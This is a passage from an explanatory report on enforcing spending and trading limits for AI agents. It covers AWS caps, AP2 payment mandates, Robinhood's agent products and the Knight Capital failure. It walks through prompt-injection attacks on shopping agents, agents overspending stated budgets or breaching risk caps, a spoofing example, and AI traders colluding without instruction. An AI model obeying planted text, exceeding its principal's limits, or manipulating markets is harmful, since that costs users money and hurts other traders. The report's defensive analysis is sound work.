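The prepaid balance gives the best guarantee, but only because the provider pays for any overrun before usage is counted. If the provider counts usage a day late and can bill the customer for a negative balance, a prepaid account is no better than the cap based on day-old data. The figures for the caps are based on a steady rate of spending. The agent kept duplicating its setup, so it probably spent more slowly at first, and a $50 cap would have triggered later than calculated but with a smaller overrun.

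The ban works faster than any cap because it checks the request to launch a machine instead of waiting for the cost. AWS customers can impose one with a service control policy, a rule that overrides the permissions of an account's logins. Schmidt argues that an agent that can launch only small machines "caps its own damage." That is too optimistic for an agent that keeps redeploying its template, although it would need about 5,400 small machines, at 5 cents an hour each, to match the DN42 agent's spending rate. The ban also doesn't cover load balancers or outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for separately.

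The operator could get a much firmer guarantee by also limiting the number of machines. Twenty small machines would together cost $1 an hour, so even if AWS took a full day to count the charges, spending would exceed a $50 cap by at most $24. This would work only if the agent couldn't buy anything else.

A refusal might also have led the agent to a better plan. The agent could have tried a small machine, which may have been all the job needed, or asked the operator for an exception. The operator had already agreed to one that day.

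When the operator shut the agent down, they promised DN42 a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a maximum scanning speed of 100 megabits a second, a thousandth of the speed originally planned. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* objects that the agent needed a human supervisor more than a speed limit. But a supervisor who relied on AWS's cost reports could also have been a day late. A key that can't launch machines would have prevented most of the bill without anyone watching. The speed limit is less reassuring because the operator didn't say whether code would enforce it or the agent would only read it in a prompt. The operator's message also included no spending limit.

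## Payments with signed limits

Payments are a good place for a hard cap because a card issuer approves or declines each purchase before it goes through, so it can refuse the first one that would exceed the limit. A cloud provider often learns what a job cost only after the machines have run. The simplest cap is a separate card or prepaid wallet that gives the agent no more money than the principal is willing to lose.

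### Cards and wallets with a ceiling

Robinhood, a US financial company, launched a credit card for AI agents in May (Robinhood, 2026). The customer connects an agent to a virtual card with its own number, sets a spending limit that only the customer can change, and chooses whether each purchase needs manual approval. By default, the agent can't access the customer's main card number or other Robinhood account information. The customer can delete the virtual card at any time.

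In one of Robinhood's examples, a business owner asks an agent to buy ingredients for a custom cake for no more than $50. That $50 is a soft limit, because it appears only in the request. If the card's limit is $500, an agent that misreads a quantity can spend $500 on flour and eggs. If the card's limit is monthly, the agent can spend another $500 the next month.

A card's spending limit also doesn't restrict who receives the money. Dakota, a payment provider, lets customers list the payees an agent may pay. Each payee has a separate budget unless the customer also sets a total. An agent that may pay $100 to each of three suppliers can spend $300. If someone adds seven more suppliers, it can spend $1,000, even though the limit per supplier hasn't changed. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also limits the total amount or the number of payments in a given period. The same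 requirement applies to replacing a payee, because the new payee's budget is unspent.

When an agent pays with only a card, the seller can't tell what the customer agreed to, and the card issuer usually sees the amount and the seller but not the items. A customer who wants to limit what the agent buys needs a way to show those limits to the companies that handle the purchase.

### How AP2 works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Standardization continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless login standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. Other parties can check the signature to see which key signed the mandate and whether the mandate has changed since.

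AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

| Role | What it does | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the order and arranges payment | Nothing that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and collects the user's consent | That the user has agreed |
| Merchant | Signs the order and supplies the goods | That the order fits the user's terms for what to buy |
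| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment details, as a digital wallet does | That the payment fits the user's terms for what to pay |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | That the payment credential covers this order |

In AP2, one company can play several roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, credential provider and processor may use one to communicate, but ordinary code must do their checks. AP2 treats any role that a language model handles as a potential attacker.

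A purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each comes in an open form, which states conditions in advance, and a closed form, which authorizes one finished order. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If the user will be away, the purchase works like this, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

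1. The user approves open checkout and payment mandates on the trusted surface, for example with a fingerprint. The mandates name the agent's key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.
2. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it, which fixes the items and the price.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents, so neither works for a different order.
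4. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the conditions in the open one. If they all hold, it releases a token that can pay for the order.
5. The merchant checks the order against the open checkout mandate and starts the payment. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.
6. The processor and the merchant issue signed receipts.

The protection comes from the fourth and fifth steps, where code run by other companies compares the order with what the user signed. The agent's signature in the third step doesn't make the order safe, since a hijacked agent would sign too. If a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether a condition is met, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order.

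### One purchase, condition by condition

Suppose a runner tells an agent to buy "running shoes, at most $120, from these sellers, by Friday," and then goes to work. AP2 defines a set of standard constraint types in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. The request translates roughly as follows:

| Condition | AP2 constraint | Kind of limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | `checkout.line_items`, with a list of acceptable products and a quantity of 1 | Behavior constraint | Merchant |
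| At most $120 | `payment.amount_range`, with a maximum of 12000 and the currency USD | Resource bound | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| From these sellers | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | Behavior constraint | Merchant for the first, credential provider and network for the second |
| By Friday | `payment.execution_date`, with Friday as `not_after` | Behavior constraint | Credential provider, and the network if involved |

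All four are hard limits if the companies run the checks. Another constraint, `payment.reference`, ties the payment to the checkout mandate, so the agent can't spend the $120 on something else. The seller list is the hardest to classify because it resembles a network allowlist, which limits what an agent can reach, but restricts where the agent may spend money it already has.

The $120 price limit is the easiest to translate. It applies to the whole payment, so the credential provider would refuse a $115 pair with $10 shipping. The maximum has to be a whole number of cents, but AP2's short example gives it as 100.50. A separate constraint for total budgets doesn't specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who confuses dollars with cents could turn the $120 limit into $1.20 or $12,000.

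"Running shoes" is harder, because AP2 matches products by their ID. The agent first has to turn the phrase into a list of particular shoes for the runner to approve. The merchant's code can then confirm that the chosen pair is on the list, but not that it is suitable for running. The check also rejects orders with extra items, such as a pair of socks.

Some requests don't fit this format. Google's documentation also gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. No standard constraint covers "close to the main stage", so either the agent lists acceptable seats before the tickets go on sale or the merchant calls the user back. Developers can define new constraint types, but must specify how code will evaluate them.

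"By Friday" becomes a limit on when the payment takes place (`payment.execution_date`), because none of the standard constraints covers delivery. The agent could pay on Friday night for shoes that arrive the following Wednesday and still pass every check. The open mandates can also have an expiry time, which AP2 recommends setting as early as the task allows. An expiry is a resource bound, since it ends the agent's access to the money whatever the agent is doing.

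Under these constraints, a hijacked agent can do little worse than buy the least suitable of the listed shoes for $120, provided it can use the mandates only once. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the shopping agent is the least trusted party in AP2, so someone else has to enforce this rule. Two sellers who check only their own orders wouldn't notice that the agent had bought shoes from both, and the runner could pay $240. The credential provider sees both payments and can refuse the second, but only if it keeps a record of the first.

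Repeated purchases depend even more on record-keeping. The user can limit them by combining `payment.agent_recurrence`, which sets how often the agent may pay, with `payment.budget`, which caps the total. Each verifier then has to add up the earlier payments. FARIGATE, which sells a gate that checks agents' payments, records both constraints as evidence but hasn't yet built the running total, so its gate alone wouldn't enforce the signed budget.

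### When a valid mandate buys the wrong thing

The merchant's code can check the order against the signed terms, but the agent that chose the order may have been misled. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent modeled on AP2's first version, with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash in all four agent roles. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first, the agent did so in all 10 trials. In 6 of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

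In a second attack, a malicious user asked the agent for other customers' stored details. The agent exposed them in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt to in 3 more. No spending limit would prevent this, because the attack involves no payment. The system accepted a claim about the user's identity without rechecking it, and that check belongs in code outside the model.

These are small samples from an older model. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%, and two in ten are consistent with a rate from about 3% to 56%. Newer models resist planted instructions better. The user was also present in these tests and would have had to approve the order, so a top ranking didn't guarantee a sale. In a purchase without the user, the agent would buy whichever permitted product it ranked first.

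Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 more systematically. They cataloged 48 threats and, assuming no added defenses, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying AP2. Eight outside raters scored a sample of the threats and arrived at the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the scores don't depend much on who assigned them. It is less certain whether the attacks would work in practice, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed and Aviv and colleagues tested them on a system they had built themselves.

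In one attack, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50. The shopping system has a second agent that compares proposed mandates with the user's request, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept deviations that seem justified. A malicious seller claims in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80 and that the payee will be chosen at checkout. The seller's quoting tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the mandate, which raises the maximum to $80 and removes the restriction on payees, and the second agent does not object.

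The trusted surface then shows the user a camera with an expected price of $50 and presents the higher ceiling and the open payee as checkout headroom. The user signs, and the seller later charges $80, which passes every check.

Both studies found attacks that succeed without breaking any signature. A valid mandate shows that the order met the signed terms, but not that the user wanted the purchase or would have chosen those terms without the seller's influence. Planted text influenced the choice among products in Debi and colleagues' test and the limit itself in the camera attack.

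A resource bound is therefore safer if the agent doesn't help write it. A separate virtual card with a $50 ceiling would have declined the $80 charge, because neither the seller's text nor the shopping agent could change that ceiling. Aviv and colleagues propose a similar safeguard within AP2. Before anyone signs, ordinary code on the trusted surface would reject a maximum above the user's own limit and flag any missing restriction on payees.

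The behavior constraints need a different fix, such as a shorter product list, which leaves planted text fewer choices to influence. If the runner approves only one pair of shoes, the agent can only decide when to buy it and from which listed seller, but the runner has already done most of the shopping.

Seller lists can also be broader than they look. If the runner permits a marketplace, the mandate names the marketplace and may not identify the smaller seller that set the terms and ships the goods. Claude Cowork's network allowlist had a similar flaw. It permitted contact with Anthropic's address, which let an attacker receive files through their own account.

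Other attacks avoid AP2's protections. AP2 operates inside a broader shopping protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), once both sides of a purchase agree to use AP2, neither may return to an unprotected checkout. Aviv and colleagues attack before that point, while the agent is still looking for the shop. The attacker offers the official address with one "l" changed to a "1." An agent that compares addresses loosely connects to the impostor and falls back to version 0.1, which has weaker protection against someone reusing a mandate.

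Another attack harms someone who never used an agent. A fraudster with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent and fills in the payment's risk information, falsely claiming that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. In the AP2 sample code that Aviv and colleagues examined, nobody verified the source of this information. The fraudster can set any limit in the mandate and has no reason to keep it low, because the money belongs to someone else.

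### Whether models keep to a stated budget

If agents reliably kept to a budget written in the prompt, most buyers could do without the signatures. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as buyers that bargained with other models over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The prompt gave the buyer a budget and told it to reject any deal over that amount, but nothing else enforced the limit.

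The models exceeded their budgets in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest negotiators, did so in 2.73%. All the violations came when the budget was below the retail price, which is when a buyer most needs the limit to hold. The violation rates at those budgets were therefore higher than these averages, which also include the two of the five budget levels that were at or above the retail price.

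Stating a generous budget caused a different problem. Some sellers asked buyers what they could afford, and many buyers answered, despite instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The sellers then raised their offers toward that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price. Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger with the smallest budget than with the largest, partly because buyers with small budgets can accept only low prices.

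A principal may do better to enforce one limit and tell the agent a lower one, or not tell it a limit. AP2 makes this easier because the maximum price is in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't normally need to see. But a merchant that processes its own payments might see it, and an agent that knows the maximum can always reveal it.

Newer models still make mistakes when the total is hard to calculate. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 291 shopping tasks that involved several items, delivery fees and five or six coupons. GPT-5.5 met the budget in 86.3% of tasks when it reasoned before answering and in 61.9% when it didn't. The best result was 87.3%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the worst was 53.6%.

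These failure rates aren't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' figures. Some of the budgets were ranges or approximate targets, so an agent could also fail by spending too little, and choosing the wrong coupons could put it over the limit by accident. But `payment.amount_range` would catch an overspend whether or not it was accidental, since the credential provider checks only the final amount.

An agent may also break a limit even if it refuses explicit requests to break it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on economic tasks, including one with a cap on how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. None of the models exceeded the cap when a user asked them to outright, but when they had only a target for returns, two broke it in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more in over 30%. The task was investing rather than shopping, and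 a request to break the limit also draws attention to it. Still, an agent's refusal to overspend when a buyer tells it to is little evidence of how it will act under pressure to find a bargain.

Agents also misjudge how much a job will cost to finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models estimate their remaining costs at each step and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness.

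The effect of mentioning a budget is hard to isolate, however. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on coding agents that separates telling an agent its cap from enforcing it. Adding any sentence to the prompt changed the results, even a placebo sentence unrelated to the budget. Any difference between a prompt that states a budget and one with no extra sentence may therefore come from the presence of an added sentence rather than from the budget.

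### Refunds and liability

Unlike a deleted file or a leaked key, a bad purchase may be reversible. If the runner's agent buys the wrong shoes for $120 and returning them costs $10, the runner loses $10. Refunds lower the average loss, but a principal can't subtract them from the blast radius in advance. If buyers recover their money 80% of the time, a mistaken $120 purchase costs $24 on average and $120 at worst.

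AP2 provides evidence for disputes but doesn't decide them. An investigator can combine a purchase's two mandates and two receipts, recompute the hashes, and establish what the user and each company saw. AP2 leaves payment networks and others to settle who pays for an agent's mistake. Google's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer and the payment company as parties that might have to pay.

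The evidence helps the buyer most when the seller is at fault. If the runner receives different shoes from those in the signed order, the seller can't deny what it promised. But if the agent bought a listed pair that the runner dislikes, the same records show that the seller did everything right, and the runner has to depend on the seller's return policy. AP2's sample order allows 30 days for returns, but no standard constraint requires the agent to choose a seller that accepts them.

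The camera buyer is in a worse position. The seller used catalog text and a quote to bring about the $80 ceiling, but the user's mandate authorizes that ceiling and doesn't include the text or the quote. Unless the shopping agent kept its own log, the signed evidence favors the seller.

Credit card law may not help much either. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges, but a charge doesn't count as unauthorized if the person who made it had the cardholder's actual or apparent authority. It isn't obvious how this applies to software the cardholder deliberately connected to the card. A signed mandate would make it harder to argue that the agent had no authority, at least for a purchase within its terms. If the agent exceeded the terms and the credential provider let the payment through, the mandate would support the cardholder's case.

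Robinhood offers help with disputes over its agent card but doesn't promise a refund. Its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, and this comparison goes beyond AP2's records if it includes the original request. Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from agents' decisions in the disclosures for its trading product, but its position on card purchases is less clear.

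The evidence may be hard to obtain. Under AP2, the shopping agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, but there is no automatic way to request it yet. A buyer in a dispute with the merchant may therefore depend on the agent's copy. Aviv and colleagues add that companies could have to delete records before a dispute begins, under rules that require them to erase personal data, and that a marketplace's signature may hide which seller was responsible.

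Refunds also take time. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) records refunds, returns and disputes as adjustments to an order, each marked pending, completed or failed. An agent that repeats a mistake every day can make several bad purchases while the first refund is still pending, so the card's ceiling has to cover all of them. A refund also often moves the loss to the seller or the card issuer, who may have done nothing wrong.

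## Trading from a separate account

An investor can't return shares that have fallen in price the way a shopper can return the wrong shoes. Some trades can also lose far more than the agent put in, whereas a $120 card payment can cost the customer at most $120. A limit on a trading agent therefore has to cover what it may trade as well as how much money it has.

### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood opened its brokerage to AI agents on May 27, 2026, the same day it launched its credit card for agents. A customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use other companies' services. The customer then opens and funds a separate account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can place trades only in that account.

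If a customer with $400,000 at Robinhood moves $5,000 into the agentic account, the agent can't trade the other $395,000, whatever instructions it follows. This is a hard resource bound, and it works without anyone judging whether a trade is wise.

The separate account limits what an agent can trade, but not what it can read. Unlike an agent that has only Robinhood's virtual card, a connected trading agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Depositing less money in the separate account doesn't reduce this access. Some of the access is useful, since an agent can't warn a customer about owning too many chip stocks without seeing the customer's other holdings.

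Robinhood suggests having agents look at news and social sentiment, and an attacker could plant instructions in that material. If a hijacked agent sent a thief the customer's exact balance and latest trades, the thief could use them to pose convincingly as Robinhood on the phone. Disconnecting the agent would stop its trading but wouldn't recover the data. Even without an attack, the data goes to the AI provider and falls under that provider's terms, as Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns.

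At first, customers had to bring their own agents. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that run inside its app and need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. In November, the financial comparison site Finder reported that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers didn't have them.

Those customers can tell the agent to show them every order first, but this is a soft limit. The June version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed a tool that simulates an order and another that places it, and an agent could presumably place an order without simulating it first.

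Approvals also become tiresome if an agent trades often. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, let automated tasks run as often as every minute. One trade a minute would mean 390 approval requests in a normal US trading day. Under the contract, pausing the agent stopped new orders but didn't cancel those it had already sent.

The customer bears the losses. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents, and warns that they may be hard to stop in real time. If a customer plans to disconnect the agent after losing $500, that $500 is therefore only a soft limit. The hard limit is, at best, the account's whole balance.

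Most customers seem to be risking modest amounts. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July. Many were experimenting, for example by setting different agents against each other, and some used their agents mainly for research. Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts by late September, and Finder later reported about 200,000. In October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said these accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). For 200,000 customers, that is an average of roughly $1,250 each, although a few large accounts could be raising it.

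US lawmakers have asked whether these limits are enough. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. They asked whether the agency had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, or restrictions on the customer data that models can access. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties and requested answers by July 31.

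That month, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) described the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as still building their frameworks for AI. In November, Finder considered the rules unfinished and noted that FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, had named agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for its members.

### When the loss can exceed the balance

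If an agent spends its whole $5,000 balance on shares, the most the customer can lose is $5,000, if the companies fail and the shares become worthless. The maximum loss is the same if the agent buys options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer can let an option expire and lose only the price it paid. But options expire worthless far more often than companies fail, so an agent that buys them is much more likely to lose the full $5,000.

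A separate account caps the loss only if it holds enough money to cover the worst outcome of every trade, which may not be true when the agent can borrow. Suppose the customer deposits $5,000, and the agent borrows another $5,000 from the broker and buys $10,000 of one company's shares. Bad news overnight cuts the price by 60%, which leaves shares worth $4,000 and a debt of $5,000. The customer has lost the deposit and still owes $1,000, plus interest. Brokers try to prevent this by selling a customer's shares before they are worth less than the loan, but they can't do so if the price falls past that point between one trade and the next.

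Trading on margin means borrowing from a broker to invest. Robinhood's *What's margin investing?* says customers must apply for it and meet eligibility requirements. It is less clear whether they can use it in an agentic account. The employee testing contract covers accounts opened with margin and warns that these accounts can lose more than the initial investment, but its terms weren't the public ones. When Robinhood extended agentic trading to crypto, it described agents as "using only the funds you deposit," in a post quoted by Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. A customer who wants a firm cap should leave margin off.

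Short selling has no maximum loss. The agent borrows 100 shares, sells them for $50 each and profits if it can buy them back for less. If a takeover offer raises the price to $120, the agent must pay $12,000 to buy back shares it sold for $5,000. It loses $7,000, which is $2,000 more than the account held. Robinhood requires margin for short positions, and in both June and November its agents could place only "long" orders for shares, which buy shares or sell ones the account already owns.

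Selling options can be just as dangerous. Suppose the agent receives $100 for a call option that obliges it to sell 100 shares at $55 each. If the price jumps to $130, it has to buy the shares for $13,000 and sell them for $5,500. Including the $100 it received, it has lost $7,400. If it had first spent the $5,000 on 100 shares at $50, it could have delivered those.

Finder reports that agents may place "long equities, options and crypto orders" but not multi-leg orders, which combine several options. That wording leaves unclear whether an agent may sell options. The ban on multi-leg orders wouldn't prevent the $7,400 loss, because selling one call is a single-leg order. It could even block a safer trade, in which the agent also pays $40 for the right to buy 100 shares at $60 and can lose no more than $440. A clearer rule would be to reject any order whose worst possible loss is more than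 the account could pay.

The available products can also change after the customer sets up the account. Robinhood started with shares, added options and crypto, and plans to add event contracts and futures. An event contract pays a fixed amount if something happens, so a buyer who pays in full can lose only the purchase price. A futures contract usually requires a deposit of a fraction of the position's value, and losses can exceed that deposit. If futures trading is permitted, a customer who put $5,000 in the account could therefore lose more than $5,000, even without transferring more money into it.

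### The Market Access Rule

US regulators faced similar problems with automated trading long before language models. In November 2010, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires both resource bounds and behavior constraints.

The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker to set resource bounds, in the form of credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for itself, and to have systems reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also constrain behavior, with checks to reject orders that seem to be mistakes because their price or size is outside set limits or because they look like duplicates. The rule calls for rejecting the order in both cases, so a warning to staff isn't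 enough.

The two kinds of check catch different errors. Suppose a customer has a $10 million threshold and a limit of 10,000 shares per order. Its program is supposed to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each but orders 100,000. That order is worth $5 million, which is within the threshold, but the size limit stops it. If the program instead sends the correct order over and over, every copy passes the size limit. The duplicate check should catch the repeats, and if it fails, the threshold stops the program after 200 orders.

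The broker must also block orders in securities that a customer may not trade, and let only approved people and accounts use its trading systems. It has to keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so a customer can't loosen them. Every year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

These thresholds don't replace a customer's own limit. The rule's financial checks are meant to limit the broker's exposure, so a broker could safely set a threshold far above what the customer is willing to lose. The rule also requires controls to be "reasonably designed," which doesn't guarantee that they will catch everything.

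### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed that a limit gives little protection if nothing enforces it. The firm handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, about a year after the rule took effect, its software sent millions of unintended orders, and it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

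The software was a router that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had updated it for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server included a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the signal that had once turned Power Peg on.

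Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and hadn't retested Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

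Many of these trades went into an internal holding account called the 33 Account. It had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from, because the account held positions from several sources.

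If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of their final value. Since 7% of $2 million is about $140,000, a connected limit might have prevented nearly all of the loss. The actual loss would have depended on how quickly the software could stop, and the limit would also have blocked legitimate trades that used the account.

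Knight did have some hard limits. One trading group's software shut down certain strategies if their losses grew too large. Another control kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the problem whatever its cause.

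The staff had a chance to find the fault before trading began. Starting around 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, the staff tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

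In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to set live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. This earlier accident should have prompted a broader review. Instead, Knight made changes that the SEC described as "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring," which did not protect against a different program failing in a different way.

Knight concluded in its own review that it complied with the Market Access Rule. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. An owner who wants to know whether an agent's limit works could learn more by placing a small order that the limit should block than by reading a list of controls.

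### Harm to other traders

Knight's trades also affected other people. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. A small account usually can't move a large company's share price, but it can still do harm in a thinly traded stock.

An agent might have 1,000 shares worth $2 each and $3,000 in cash. It could place orders to buy 1,500 more shares at $1.95 that it intends to cancel. If other traders mistake these orders for real demand and bid $2.10, the agent can sell them its shares, cancel the orders and make $100. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States. The separate account doesn't stop it because the agent never borrows, sells short or risks more than its balance.

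A rule against spoofing is hard to write as code because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Placing an order is spoofing if the trader already intends to cancel it. A monitor can look for suspicious patterns, but it can't observe intent, and it isn't obvious whose intent matters when a model chose the orders. Under the employee testing contract, users took full responsibility for manipulative trading by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it."

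Agents could also harm the market by all doing the same thing. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data will make similar trades, and that false rumors or prompt injection could influence them. If a planted rumor led 5,000 agents to put $1,000 each into one obscure stock, whoever planted it could sell to them as they bought $5 million of the stock, even though each customer's loss would stay within the account's limit.

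*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) put language models into a simulated stock market and assigned them roles such as value investor or market maker. The models kept to their assigned strategies, and the market developed bubbles, as real markets do. Models that follow their prompts this closely may trade alike if their owners give them similar prompts.

Trading programs may also learn to avoid competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several traders had private information about an asset's value. Each trader was a separate program that learned by trial and error how much to buy or sell. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned higher profits than they would have by competing. As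 a result, prices reflected less of what the traders knew.

A simplified example shows how two traders can both make more money by buying less. They know that a $100 share is worth $112, and every 25 shares they buy raises the price by $1. Both pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 100 shares, the price reaches $108 and each makes $400. If each buys only 75, the price reaches $106 and each makes $450. But if one buys 100 while the other buys 75, the first makes $500 and the second makes $375, so each is tempted to buy more.

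Two things kept the programs from cheating. In some markets, they learned to treat an unexpected price as a sign that another trader had cheated by trading too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. This worked only when there was so little random trading that the price revealed what others had done. In other markets, programs that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped trying such trades, so they never discovered that those trades were profitable on average. Since the programs all learned in the same way, they all made this mistake.

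A position cap can't prevent this kind of collusion, because the traders do it by trading less. In the example, a cap of $8,000 per trader would even force both to stop at 75 shares, which is the collusive outcome. A ban on agreements between agents wouldn't help either, since the programs never made one.

These results apply more directly to hedge funds than to an agent with $1,250 on Robinhood, because such an agent rarely has private information and competes with thousands of other traders. The programs were also much simpler than language models and needed a lot of practice, though language models may need less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing sellers, and the models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to their prompts'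 wording affected how high the prices went.

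## Which failures each kind of limit stops

Neither a cap on positions nor a ban on agreements between trading programs stops them from colluding. Most other failures are easier to limit, but a limit that works well against one may be useless against another. The table covers nine failures. Its ratings apply when code enforces the limit wherever it can and the limit works as intended. "Stops" means the limit can prevent the harm altogether, "shrinks" means it makes the harm smaller or less likely, and "misses" means it makes little difference.

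| Failure | Resource bound | Behavior constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Shrinks it to the cap plus any spending during the delay | Misses it, unless the rule counts repeats |
| Misunderstood task | Shrinks it | Shrinks it if the rule's author foresaw the mistake |
| Many small losses under the cap | Misses them | Misses them if it judges each action alone |
| Agent hijacked by outside text | Shrinks it to what the agent can reach | Shrinks it |
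| Harmful request from the principal | Misses it if the principal sets the bound | Shrinks it if someone else sets the rule |
| Leaked information | A budget misses it; blocking access to the data stops it | Shrinks it |
| Cheap but irreversible acts | A budget misses them; withholding access stops them | Stops those that code can recognize |
| Harm to outsiders | A budget misses it; removing network access stops most of it | Shrinks it |
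| Agent that works around restrictions | Stops it if the boundary has no gaps | Misses routes that nobody thought to forbid |

Budgets and access limits are both resource bounds, but they prevent different failures. A budget limits only what the agent uses up, so it doesn't stop the agent from leaking a file or harassing a stranger.

### Loops, mistakes and slow losses

Caps work well against runaway loops because they can stop a loop without detecting it. The DN42 agent kept applying the same template, and no copy was worse than the first, so a rule could have caught this only by counting repeats, as brokers' checks for duplicate orders do. A cap still has to limit the right quantity. An agent that sends a customer the same email 10,000 times spends almost nothing, so it needs a limit on emails.

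A cap also limits the cost of a misunderstood task, but it can't make the result useful. If the researcher wants transcripts and the agent produces summaries, the agent has spent the $50 without breaking any rule. A rule helps when its author anticipated the misunderstanding, as Yang and colleagues did when they added a sentence on scope to each request. An access limit requires less foresight. If the agent's login can't open a colleague's files, the agent can't delete them, even if the user forgot to mention them.

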